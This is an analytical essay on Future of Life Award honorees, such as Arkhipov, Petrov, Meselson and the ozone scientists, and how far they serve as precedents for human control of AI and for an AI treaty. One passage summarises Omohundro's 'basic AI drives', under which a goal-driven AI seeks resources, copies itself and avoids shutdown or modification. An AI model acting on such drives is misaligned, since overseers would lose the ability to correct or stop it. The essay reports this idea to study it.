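# The Future of Life Award's honorees as precedents for governing AI

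## The award and its connection to AI

The Future of Life Award honors people who helped avert a catastrophe and got little recognition for it at the time. It comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has campaigned since 2014 on large-scale risks from technology, above all artificial intelligence. The first award, in 2017, went to the family of a Soviet naval officer. Later winners include a campaigner against biological weapons, three people who helped save the ozone layer, and the makers of two films about nuclear war.

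FLI is better known for its campaigns on AI. Its open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in the development of advanced systems and drew more than 33,000 signatures, according to FLI's *2023 Annual Report*. In 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would stay until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. The award's winners look like counterexamples to a common objection to such proposals, that nobody can hold back a technology this useful. Advocates can use them as precedents, past cases which suggest that people could do something similar now. How strong these precedents are depends on whether the history happened as FLI tells it, and on whether AI resembles the earlier cases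 in the respects that mattered.

### Rules and winners

FLI honors people who "helped make today dramatically better than it might otherwise have been", according to its *Future of Life Award* page. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funds the prize of $50,000 for each winner. Members of the public can nominate candidates and receive $3,000 if their candidate wins. FLI applies the condition about recognition loosely, since Carl Sagan, a 2022 winner, was already one of the most famous scientists in the United States when he took up nuclear winter.

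| Year | Winners | Achievement, as FLI states it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Vasili Arkhipov | Averting nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis |
| 2018 | Stanislav Petrov | Averting nuclear war by overriding a Soviet early-warning system |
| 2019 | Matthew Meselson | Campaigning for the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning such weapons |
| 2020 | Viktor Zhdanov, William Foege | Contributing to the eradication of smallpox |
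| 2021 | Joseph Farman, Susan Solomon, Stephen Andersen | Protecting the ozone layer |
| 2022 | Jeannie Peterson, Paul Crutzen, John Birks, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan, Georgiy Stenchikov, Alan Robock | Developing and popularizing the science of nuclear winter, the global cooling that soot from burning cities would cause |
| 2023 | Nicholas Meyer, Edward Hume, Brandon Stoddard, Walter F. Parkes, Lawrence Lasker | Reducing the risk of nuclear war through storytelling |
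| 2024 | James H. Moor, Batya Friedman, Steve Omohundro | Laying the foundations of modern computer ethics and AI safety |

Fifteen of the 24 winners got the award for something to do with nuclear war, and only the last three got it for work on computers. FLI seems to have given no award since 2024. Its list of winners still ended with that year in March 2026, and it announced no new award in a year of newsletter summaries up to December 2026, although its *Communications* page still described the award as a yearly event in October. The AI Impact Awards, which the Federation of American Scientists (2026) presented in May 2026 at an event with FLI, are a separate prize.

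The 2020 award differs from the others, whose winners all dealt with something that people had made. Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox to the World Health Assembly in 1958. Foege, an American epidemiologist who worked in Nigeria in the 1960s, helped show that the campaign did not need to vaccinate everyone. Health workers could stop the virus from spreading by finding each outbreak early and vaccinating the people around it. Smallpox was gone by 1979. In the title of a video about the award, FLI puts the number of lives saved at 200 million.

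The smallpox campaign is an appealing precedent for governing AI because the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on it during the Cold War, though neither had much to lose by doing so. Smallpox was not a commercial product, and a country that eliminated the disease saved lives at once, whatever its rivals did. By contrast, a government that gives up a powerful AI system while its rivals keep theirs puts itself at a disadvantage.

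### How closely FLI ties the award to AI

None of the award citations before 2024 mentions AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also publishes remarks by eight staff members on the award's purpose, and none of them mentions AI either. They talk mostly about gratitude, hope and what one person can do. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, praises people who "quietly and effectively nudged the world away from the precipice". Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, says the winners show that a single individual can change the course of history for the better.

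FLI came closer to drawing a general lesson in its publicity for the 2021 award. It worked with the YouTube channel MinuteEarth on a video called "How to Solve Every Crisis", which combined the story of smallpox with that of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals. Gilgallon (2021), in FLI's *Special Newsletter*, described the video as a set of lessons for dealing with global threats, including ecological collapse, pandemics "and beyond". AI may well be one of the threats covered by "beyond", but readers have to infer this.

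FLI linked the award to AI in its 2023 annual report, where Max Tegmark, its president, and Aguirre wrote that the films *WarGames* and *The Day After* showed how powerful narratives can drive positive change. They called this lesson "particularly relevant" to helping people grasp the promise and peril of advanced AI. Their point was about persuasion, and they did not argue that because the superpowers reined in their missiles, governments can rein in AI. FLI acted on it the same year by helping to make "Artificial Escalation", a short film in which AI inside nuclear command systems speeds a crisis out of human control.

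The 2024 winners' connection to AI needs no analogy. Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth who received the award posthumously, wrote the article "What Is Computer Ethics?". FLI's *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024) credits him with two related ideas. The first is that computers have "logical malleability", meaning that a programmer can shape one to do almost anything that reduces to inputs, outputs and logical steps. The second is that computers therefore keep giving people new things to do for which no rules exist yet, gaps that Moor called "policy vacuums".

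Friedman, a professor at the University of Washington, founded value sensitive design, a method in which engineers consider everyone a technology will affect, including people who never use it. On StarTalk's *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*, she gave an example from Washington State, where her lab put draft rules on court technology before panels of former prisoners, immigrants, rural residents and court administrators. People told the lab that if someone was going to deny them parole, they wanted to hear it from a human being. The drafting committee added a principle on human touch, and the state's Supreme Court approved it.

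In the same program, Omohundro, an AI researcher, described an idea he had worked out about twenty years earlier. Almost any AI system with a simple goal, even winning at chess, would, he reasoned, have reason to acquire resources, copy itself and avoid being switched off or changed, because each would help it achieve that goal. He called these tendencies the basic AI drives, and much of the later worry about losing control of AI starts from the same idea.

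Honoring Moor, Friedman and Omohundro differs from citing an older case, such as ozone, as a precedent. The outcome of the ozone case is known, but anyone who cites it must argue that AI is similar enough to expect a similar outcome. These three wrote about computers, so their work applies to AI without an analogy, but the outcome for AI is still unknown. Javorsky credits them with the vocabulary and frameworks of today's debates, though a field can have both and still fail to prevent the harm it describes. The 2024 award is evidence that concern about AI has a serious intellectual history, but not that anyone can contain the risk.

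FLI's most direct use of precedent for AI lies outside the award. In June 2026 it released "Can Diplomats Save The World Again?", a short film about past breakthroughs in international cooperation. The word "again" presents those breakthroughs as precedents for AI. According to FLI's *What does global governance of AI look like?*, the film came out with the AI Treaty Builder, an online tool that lets visitors assemble the parts of an international agreement on AI.

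Press coverage of the award has been modest and mostly friendly. A Vox profile of Tegmark featured it, according to FLI's *October 2022 Newsletter*. StarTalk, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast, hosted winners in 2021 and 2024, though it thanked FLI for supporting the later episode. Moor's former department at Dartmouth reprinted FLI's press release. There seems to be little independent criticism of the award, but this is weak evidence for or against it, since few people bother to criticize a prize. The objections worth considering come from scholars who have written about historical comparison more generally.

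### What a precedent can show

One clear case of humanity giving up a profitable technology refutes the claim that it never does so, however many failures there have been elsewhere. But precedents alone are a poor guide to how likely success is, because estimating that also requires knowing about the attempts that failed. A prize committee that wants eight successes will find them if campaigns against dangerous technologies succeed nine times in ten, but also if only one in a hundred succeeds and there have been a thousand campaigns. The list of winners would look the same either way, so nobody can infer the success rate from it.

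Selecting successes means drawing lessons only from cases that ended well, which hides how often the same approach failed. The award has this problem by design, because FLI can hardly give a prize for averting a catastrophe to someone who tried and failed. FLI's outreach team also runs the award, and it aims to emphasize positive steps people can take to reduce extreme risks. That aim is sensible for outreach, but it means the winners are not a representative sample.

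Some of the missing cases are well known. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and failures feature prominently in them. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to promote secrecy about fission research before the atomic bomb existed, and one of these works judges his success to be limited or ambiguous at best. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. Hatz counts such failures among the useful parts of the analogy because they warn against proposals that lock in one country's lead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also uses bad examples, citing oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding what to do, though it adds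 that AI companies need not share those companies' motives.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and policy, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that selection can also lead people to underestimate how often restraint succeeds, because few people hear about the terrible weapons that were never built. His examples include Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Elsewhere he says his full list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation.

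The list does counter pessimism, but its individual entries are hard to interpret. Maas grants that some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive, and others because of infighting. He finds that only a few were stopped by genuine concern about risk, by treaties or by public pressure. One or two of his explanations look doubtful. He attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to the masculine image of petrol engines, but weak batteries seem to explain most of it. Many entries also concern a decision by one country, which does not slow development worldwide if other countries continue.

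One of his cases does include a count of the failures. States considered or undertook some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. That record is impressive, but if a single superintelligent system could cause the disaster that campaigners fear, it would not be enough for most developers to stop.

A skeptic who accepts that restraint has sometimes worked can still argue that it will not work for AI. Maas concedes much of this in his Verfassungsblog essay. Past projects were easier to stop when their payoff was distant and uncertain and they earned nothing in the meantime, when one institution owned them, or when the public disliked them. Maas thought these features were weak or absent in AI, and concluded that history offers no "blueprint". He was writing in 2022, and public dislike of AI, at least, may have grown since.

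The choice of analogy can change policy. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Maas examines cases where it materially influenced the regulation of the internet. He also surveys 55 analogies for AI, according to The Living Library. In his view, none of them is strictly right or wrong, and *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, in The Regulatory Review, reports his advice that policymakers choose among them carefully. An advocate who cites the ozone layer and an opponent who cites the nuclear arms race are both making such a choice.

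The best defense of FLI's stories is that they show restraint is possible, without claiming that it is likely. Some people say it is impossible. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published an essay called "The future of AI is already written", whose message, according to Drago in *Technocalvinism*, is that you can't beat them, so you might as well join them. One success is enough to refute the claim that restraint is impossible, however that success was chosen. Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, gives an example from outside the award. Between 1997 and 2002, the magazine WIRED regularly argued that human cloning was the future and that everyone should get used to it. More than twenty years later, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

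Several advocates outside FLI use precedent in this limited way. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that proposes a treaty, cites the agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol. The speaker asks the audience to conclude only that such things "have been done before to some extent", and warns them not to think the proposal is normal or safe. In *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode with the 2021 winner Susan Solomon, the host hoped that the ozone treaty "debunks the spell we're under of inevitability", according to Matter's transcript.

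Someone who believes in inevitability can still reply that restraint only delays the outcome. The precedents that lasted are the useful ones for answering this. The defense also depends on accurate history, because a rescue that never happened, or that would have happened anyway, is not evidence against inevitability.

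## Two soviet officers and the case for human control

The first two Future of Life Awards went to Soviet officers who, according to FLI, prevented a nuclear war by refusing to act on a mistaken belief that the Americans were attacking. Advocates of human control over AI often cite such stories. Both men behaved well under great pressure, but popular accounts overstate how much depended on them.

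### Vasili Arkhipov and submarine B-59

On October 1, 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo unknown to the US Navy. The captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. On October 24, during the blockade of Cuba, the Navy issued a procedure in which its ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges to signal submarines to surface. The State Department sent it to the Soviet foreign ministry, but the Soviet commanders later said it never reached them. Peace News, however, reports that at least one of the four submarines, B-59, did receive it.

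By October 27, American warships had surrounded B-59. Some of the charges they dropped were more dangerous than the procedure intended. John Peterson, a lieutenant on one of the destroyers, recalled that his crew packed hand grenades into toilet roll tubes so they would sink before exploding beside the hull, according to a press report republished by the National Security Archive. Inside the submarine, the batteries were almost flat, the temperature had passed 45°C, and men were fainting from carbon dioxide.

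*55 Years After Preventing Nuclear Attack, Arkhipov Honored* (Davey, 2017) gives FLI's account of what followed. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided to fire the nuclear torpedo. Three officers had to agree, and Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, said no. He thus "single-handedly prevented nuclear war".

Much of this comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-interception team on board. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he says that Savitsky ordered the torpedo officer to ready the weapon, shouting that war might already have started. But Orlov describes no veto. He recalls that Savitsky controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

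Other officers describe a second dangerous moment, after the submarine had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022) draws here on an interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines. American planes flew low over B-59 with searchlights on, firing their guns. Savitsky concluded that he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but the signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signaling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him.

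Two officers from B-59, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, confirm that Savitsky ordered the dive and called for the torpedo. But neither they nor Orlov nor Ketov saw the exchange on the tower, and the accounts differ on how far the torpedo order got. The Archive says it never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. That officer was Leonenko, and Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the historian Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*, quotes him passing on the order to prepare for firing.

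Arkhipov's own version is the least dramatic. In his only known public statement on the incident, a 1997 talk published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he said the searchlights had blinded the captain, Savitsky, who "physically could not give any orders". By the time Savitsky could see again, the plane was clearly firing past the submarine. Arkhipov claimed no part in stopping a launch. He may have been protecting the navy's reputation, since he opened the talk by attacking a newspaper for revealing the story.

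FLI is probably right about the rule of consent. Svetlana Savranskaya, who directs the Archive's Russian programs, says that two other officers would have had to confirm the captain's order. But no firsthand account describes Arkhipov casting a veto, and "single-handedly" is wrong. In Plokhy's account, Gary Slaughter, a 23-year-old American ensign on the destroyer Cony, was flashing an apology for the plane's behavior by searchlight, and Arkhipov saw it from the tower. The blocked stairway also gave Arkhipov time, and Savitsky had to be willing to listen.

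It is also uncertain whether a launch would have led to general war. The torpedo could have damaged much of an American carrier group, and the United States had dozens of nuclear-armed bombers in the air. But Kennedy and Khrushchev both dreaded nuclear war. The historian Sergey Radchenko, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the evidence "contradictory oral history" and agrees with a colleague who put the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions at "exceedingly small". That estimate seems too confident when so little about the scene is certain. The testimony does support the view that Arkhipov probably helped to stop a frightened captain from using a nuclear weapon.

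### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the command center near Moscow that monitored American missile fields by satellite. A siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The computer reported one missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but he doubted the alarm. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) reports that his training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, so five made no sense to him. He also thought an attack out of the blue unlikely, even in a tense year. The radars had not confirmed a launch, and the satellite system, Oko, had entered service only the previous December and was known to be unreliable. Chatham House, a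 research institute in London, reports that even the alarm's high reliability rating made him suspicious, because the system should not have been able to give it in those conditions. He later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but he reported a false alarm.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out the probable cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite was almost 32,000 kilometers up and viewed a missile field in Montana from a very shallow angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, though, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up, and high clouds then reflected sunlight straight into the infrared sensor, where it resembled the hot exhaust of a missile. The computer counted another launch each time another cloud reflected sunlight into the sensor.

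Whether Petrov prevented a war depends mainly on how the Soviet leadership would have responded if he had confirmed the warning. *Happy Petrov Day!* (2015), an essay republished by FLI, said that Soviet policy was launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, says this was not Soviet policy. In a post for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he writes that Soviet planners intended to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. Three more command centers were above Petrov's, and the highest, at the General Staff, had probably received the alarm automatically before he gave his opinion. If everyone there had believed it, they would have contacted the country's leaders. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes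 the next step as a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything. The leadership would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

Other false alarms support him. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site, showing it off to a visiting party official, ran training data that simulated a Chinese missile attack. The alarm reached the General Staff, and a command center canceled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Nobody had begun the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centers an order to go on combat alert, and the staff of all but one recognized the order as a mistake.

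Podvig admits that his evidence is thin. Hardly any documents on these incidents are available, so he relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He also says nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. A preliminary command that autumn would have been dangerous in itself. Still, his account is more convincing than the popular one. Petrov deserves credit for contradicting a computer whose designers were proud that it left little to human judgment. But the Soviet Union's main protection against a false alarm was its decision, years earlier, not to launch on a warning alone.

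### Keeping a human in the loop

At the ceremony for Petrov in New York, the mathematician Hannah Fry said that as algorithms take over more human decisions, it is sometimes crucial to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a machine's output before it leads to action. The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2018* (2018) page includes her remark and praises Petrov for ignoring algorithms and following his gut.

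FLI applied the same lesson to a second scare from 1983. That November, NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. FLI wrote in its newsletter *Save the EU AI Act* that Soviet forces went on high alert. It asked readers to imagine that RYaN, which it described as Soviet intelligence analysis software, could have launched a strike on its own. RYaN was a KGB program that looked for signs of an American first strike. It included a computer model with more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*.

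Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The National Security Archive (2018) published documents in which senior officials, to varying degrees, feared an attack under cover of the exercise, while Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, treats much of the usual story as myth. FLI's hypothetical works either way, since software that mistook an exercise for an attack could have started a war by itself. But the hypothetical also shows a weakness in human control, because a leader with sole control over the launch would still have relied on bad information. RYaN's reports were often inflated, as Chatham House notes, and they made Moscow want even more of them.

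In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed removing people from the launch decision by having a reserve command post launch automatically once it had detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Podvig finds that the idea lacked support among top leaders and that the system never operated this way. This is arguably a better precedent than Petrov for keeping AI away from launch decisions, because a government facing a powerful enemy considered full automation and rejected it.

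Recent commitments follow the same principle. In November 2023 FLI screened its film "Artificial Escalation" at the US Capitol and hosted Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu to discuss their bill, which would have barred federal spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political, with no way to verify that either side complies.

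Even if every government kept such a promise, people might approve whatever the machine recommended. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, said on FLI's podcast *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2018) that this tendency, known as automation bias, worried him deeply. He feared that officials would say humans were in charge, while the way those humans received information led them to "surrender judgment to the machines". Petrov resisted automation bias partly because Oko was new and faulty. A better system would give fewer false alarms, but its operators would have less practice at doubting it and might find its rare errors harder to recognize. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist on the same podcast, thought the outcome would depend as much on training and doctrine as on the technology.

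Another officer might have believed the alarm. Petrov was covering for a sick colleague that night. He was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the main computer, and he had less military background than many of his colleagues. Nearly everyone who received the mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s recognized the error, which is somewhat reassuring, but one center obeyed it.

A human presence does not guarantee good judgment either. Less than four weeks before Petrov's shift, a Soviet fighter pilot shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. People made every important decision. The pilot reported that the plane had flashing lights, but the ground controllers, who had confused it with an American spy plane, ordered him to fire. On B-59, too, the danger came from a person. The submarine's history supports requiring several people to agree,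 but it provides little evidence about whether people are wiser than machines.

Some automation might make a crisis safer. Scharre and Horowitz suggested that AI could give leaders a clearer picture of what an enemy was doing, or more time to think. A sensible rule would therefore let machines detect and analyze, but keep the decision to launch with people who have the time, information and authority to refuse.

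FLI's guests and founders have disagreed about how much to expect from individuals. At the 2017 ceremony, Jaan Tallinn said that the coming century's technologies could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that "we will badly need more people like Arkhipov". A year later, Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, told the audience at Petrov's ceremony that humanity could not go on relying on "luck and heroes". She wanted to eliminate the weapons. Her argument is stronger, because nobody can ensure that the right officer will be on duty.

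### From launching weapons to building AI

Petrov and Arkhipov each faced a decision at a definite moment and could object before anyone did something irreversible. People building advanced AI may never face such a moment. A company could reach a dangerous capability through thousands of ordinary choices about data, chips, training and release, most of them harmless on their own. An engineer who refuses to take part may only delay the work until a colleague takes over, and rival companies can continue theirs.

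Companies or governments could create such moments deliberately, for instance by requiring several people to approve a large training run or the release of a new model. B-59's rule of consent is a reasonable model. But Petrov could dismiss the alarm because he knew roughly what a real attack would look like. People asked to approve the first superintelligent system would have no comparable knowledge of how to recognize a dangerous one, and they would probably be under commercial pressure to say yes.

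Refusal is easier when the question is how a customer may use an existing system. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused an ultimatum from the US Department of War. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) commended Anthropic, OpenAI and leading researchers at AI companies for holding to two limits: AI should never kill people without meaningful human control, and nobody should use it for mass surveillance of US citizens.

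Tegmark did not compare them with Petrov or Arkhipov, though a reader who knows the award might. The comparison is weak in one important respect, because the officers acted within minutes and nobody could have replaced them before the danger passed, whereas a customer has time to find another supplier when a company refuses. Tegmark called on all AI companies to do the same, but he also warned against leaving people's safety and rights to depend on rules that a company sets for itself. He wanted lawmakers to write the limits into law, and he called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in the United States and worldwide.

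## Two treaties as models for an agreement on AI

A law that limits AI in one country doesn't bind developers elsewhere, so campaigners have turned to treaties. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, point out that governments have dealt with global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the agency that inspects countries for chemical weapons.

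Two of the Future of Life Awards honor work on very different treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans a type of weapon but has no inspectors. The Montreal Protocol phased out a group of commercial chemicals in stages, and its parties backed the cuts with trade penalties and money. A member of FLI's staff has presented the BWC as a model for an agreement on AI, but the Montreal Protocol is the better model.

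### Matthew Meselson and the Biological Weapons Convention

Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the summer of 1963. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the Army's center for biological weapons in Maryland, he asked why the United States made anthrax and heard that it was much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson saw this as a reason to stop, because the United States already had nuclear weapons, which most countries could not afford, and developing a cheap alternative would show weaker countries how to threaten American cities.

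He made this argument in Washington for the rest of the decade. He helped organize a petition by about 5,000 scientists, and in 1969 he sent papers to Henry Kissinger, a Harvard colleague who had become Richard Nixon's national security adviser. That November Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stockpile, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union, which had wanted to ban biological and chemical weapons together, accepted a separate treaty in 1971, and governments began signing the BWC in April 1972. It now has 189 parties, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026).

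Meselson was one of several influences on Nixon. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, had pressed for a review of the program, and Congress had grown hostile after nerve agent from an Army test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968. FLI's claim for Meselson is still fair, because the host of its podcast episode *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021) credits him only with "contributions" to the ban.

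### Javorsky's comparison with AI

In 2023, soon after FLI's open letter calling for a pause, Javorsky contrasted nuclear technology with biotechnology in *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*. Nuclear energy is more than 600 times safer than oil, she wrote, but few countries are willing to use it because the public first learned of nuclear technology through the bomb and then saw the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Biology fared better because the superpowers agreed that weapons that were easy to obtain and impossible to control were in nobody's interest. The pause in the arms race gave scientists and regulators time to set strict standards, and biotechnology flourished under them, producing mRNA vaccines at record speed during the COVID-19 pandemic. She wanted the world to come together over AI in the same way.

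The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson found that explanation plausible for years. He could not show that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant until he led a team to the city in 1992. Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the program had continued. So only one superpower gave up its biological weapons, and one of the treaty's leading champions could not tell from outside that the other was cheating.

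The United States also lost little when Nixon gave up biological weapons. Trials in the 1960s suggested that they could work over large areas, but they acted slowly and depended on the weather, and the country could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A government that gave up the most advanced AI would lose far more, because it would expect military and commercial advantages from the technology.

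Javorsky's point about control is her strongest. If nobody could control a superintelligent system, a country would gain nothing by building it first. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt, makes the same argument in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. He says a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner too. This argument works only on governments that believe they could not control the system. Soviet leaders evidently thought they could control at least some biological weapons, and they had some reason to think so, because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person.

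Her claim about biotechnology is weaker. The BWC did not pause civilian research or set the safety standards she praises. National regulators wrote most of those standards, and American scientists and officials drew up the first rules for genetic engineering in the mid-1970s. The history does show that an industry can thrive alongside a ban on weapons. But companies can make vaccines without making biological weapons, while an AI system that discovers drugs could be the same one that people fear losing control of.

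This makes a banned AI hard to define. The BWC's drafters had a similar difficulty, since laboratories need dangerous germs for research. They solved it by banning agents and toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. A rule based on purpose would not stop superintelligence, because a company could build it for peaceful purposes and still lose control of it. Negotiators would need a measurable threshold, such as the computing power used to train a model, though this is only a rough guide to danger.

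The BWC still gives its parties no way to check on each other. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Negotiators spent years designing an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing military and commercial secrets. AI companies would probably raise the same objection. Verification is much better for nuclear technology, the model Javorsky rejects, because international inspectors visit sites in dozens of countries.

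Talks on verifying the BWC have resumed but are moving slowly. A working group is discussing compliance and verification as one of seven topics and must report to a review conference in 2027. After its August 2026 session it had only five negotiating days left, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), and members still disagreed sharply about controls on transferring biological materials and technology. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group on December 7 that AI and other advances were making biological weapons easier to obtain, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also credited the treaty with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years. His claim is plausible, since no government now openly claims a right to such weapons,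 but the treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of the weapons' limited usefulness.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as refrigerants that, unlike ammonia, were neither toxic nor explosive. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from skin cancer and cataracts. They expected a few percent of the ozone to be lost over a century. Many Americans gave up spray cans in response, though Europeans kept buying them.

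Joseph Farman, a geophysicist with the British Antarctic Survey, found that the ozone loss was far worse. In 1982 his readings at Halley Bay in Antarctica showed a drop of around 40%. NASA had reported nothing unusual, so he suspected his instrument and ordered a new one. It confirmed the drop, and his older data showed that the decline had started in 1977. He published in 1985, after his team found a similar loss at a second site 1,000 miles away.

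Susan Solomon, then a 29-year-old American chemist, worked out why. Her computer model produced a hole once she included chemical reactions on the surfaces of clouds in the extremely cold Antarctic stratosphere. In 1986 she led an expedition there and measured one chlorine compound at about a hundred times its normal level. Some scientists still thought the hole might have another cause, and Stephen Andersen, the third winner, recalls them advising negotiators to wait. The negotiators went ahead in September 1987, the same year aircraft flew into the hole and collected the data that convinced most researchers.

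Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the protocol in Montreal that month, which fits Solomon's recollection of "some 25". The Center for Humane Technology's web page for its interview with her wrongly says that "all 198 UN member nations" were there. The UN has 193 members, and 198 is the number of parties that had joined decades later. The treaty began with a small group that gave others reasons to follow. The mistake matters for AI because it makes the treaty look as though it needed the whole world's consent from the start.

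The first commitments were modest. Solomon described them in 2025 as a freeze on production, but the 1987 text also scheduled a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998. Even this was not hard, according to Andersen, because about 30% of CFCs were still going into spray cans and other conveniences. The parties met every few years, added chemicals to the list and brought the deadlines forward. They could do this because governments had signed a framework convention in Vienna in 1985 that set up the process before anyone agreed on cuts. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, ask whether AI could have a similar convention, with general duties first and details in later protocols. Such a convention would suit a technology that changes quickly, but only if the dangerous systems arrive slowly enough for governments to strengthen a weak first agreement.

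Countries had strong reasons to join. Those that stayed out would lose access to the chemicals before the phase-out was complete. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund covered the cost of switching.

Expert panels told the parties how much more they could do. One covered the science and another the effects on health and the environment. Andersen, an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, co-chaired a third, on technology and costs. He recruited engineers from organizations already committed to protecting the ozone layer rather than seeking a balance of interests, because he reasoned that these engineers needed solutions and would find them faster. The chair of the committee on halon, a fire-extinguishing agent, also led the body that set American standards for using it. Whenever a substitute appeared, he could withdraw that body's approval for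 the use of halon it replaced.

The treaty pushed companies to look for substitutes for CFCs. Solomon calls it an urban myth that industry already had them ready. In January 1988, four months after the signing, AT&T announced that a solvent made from orange and lemon peel and pine trees could clean half of all electronics at least as well as a CFC. McDonald's gave up CFC foam packaging after a teacher and her class wrote to complain and a survey showed that customers agreed.

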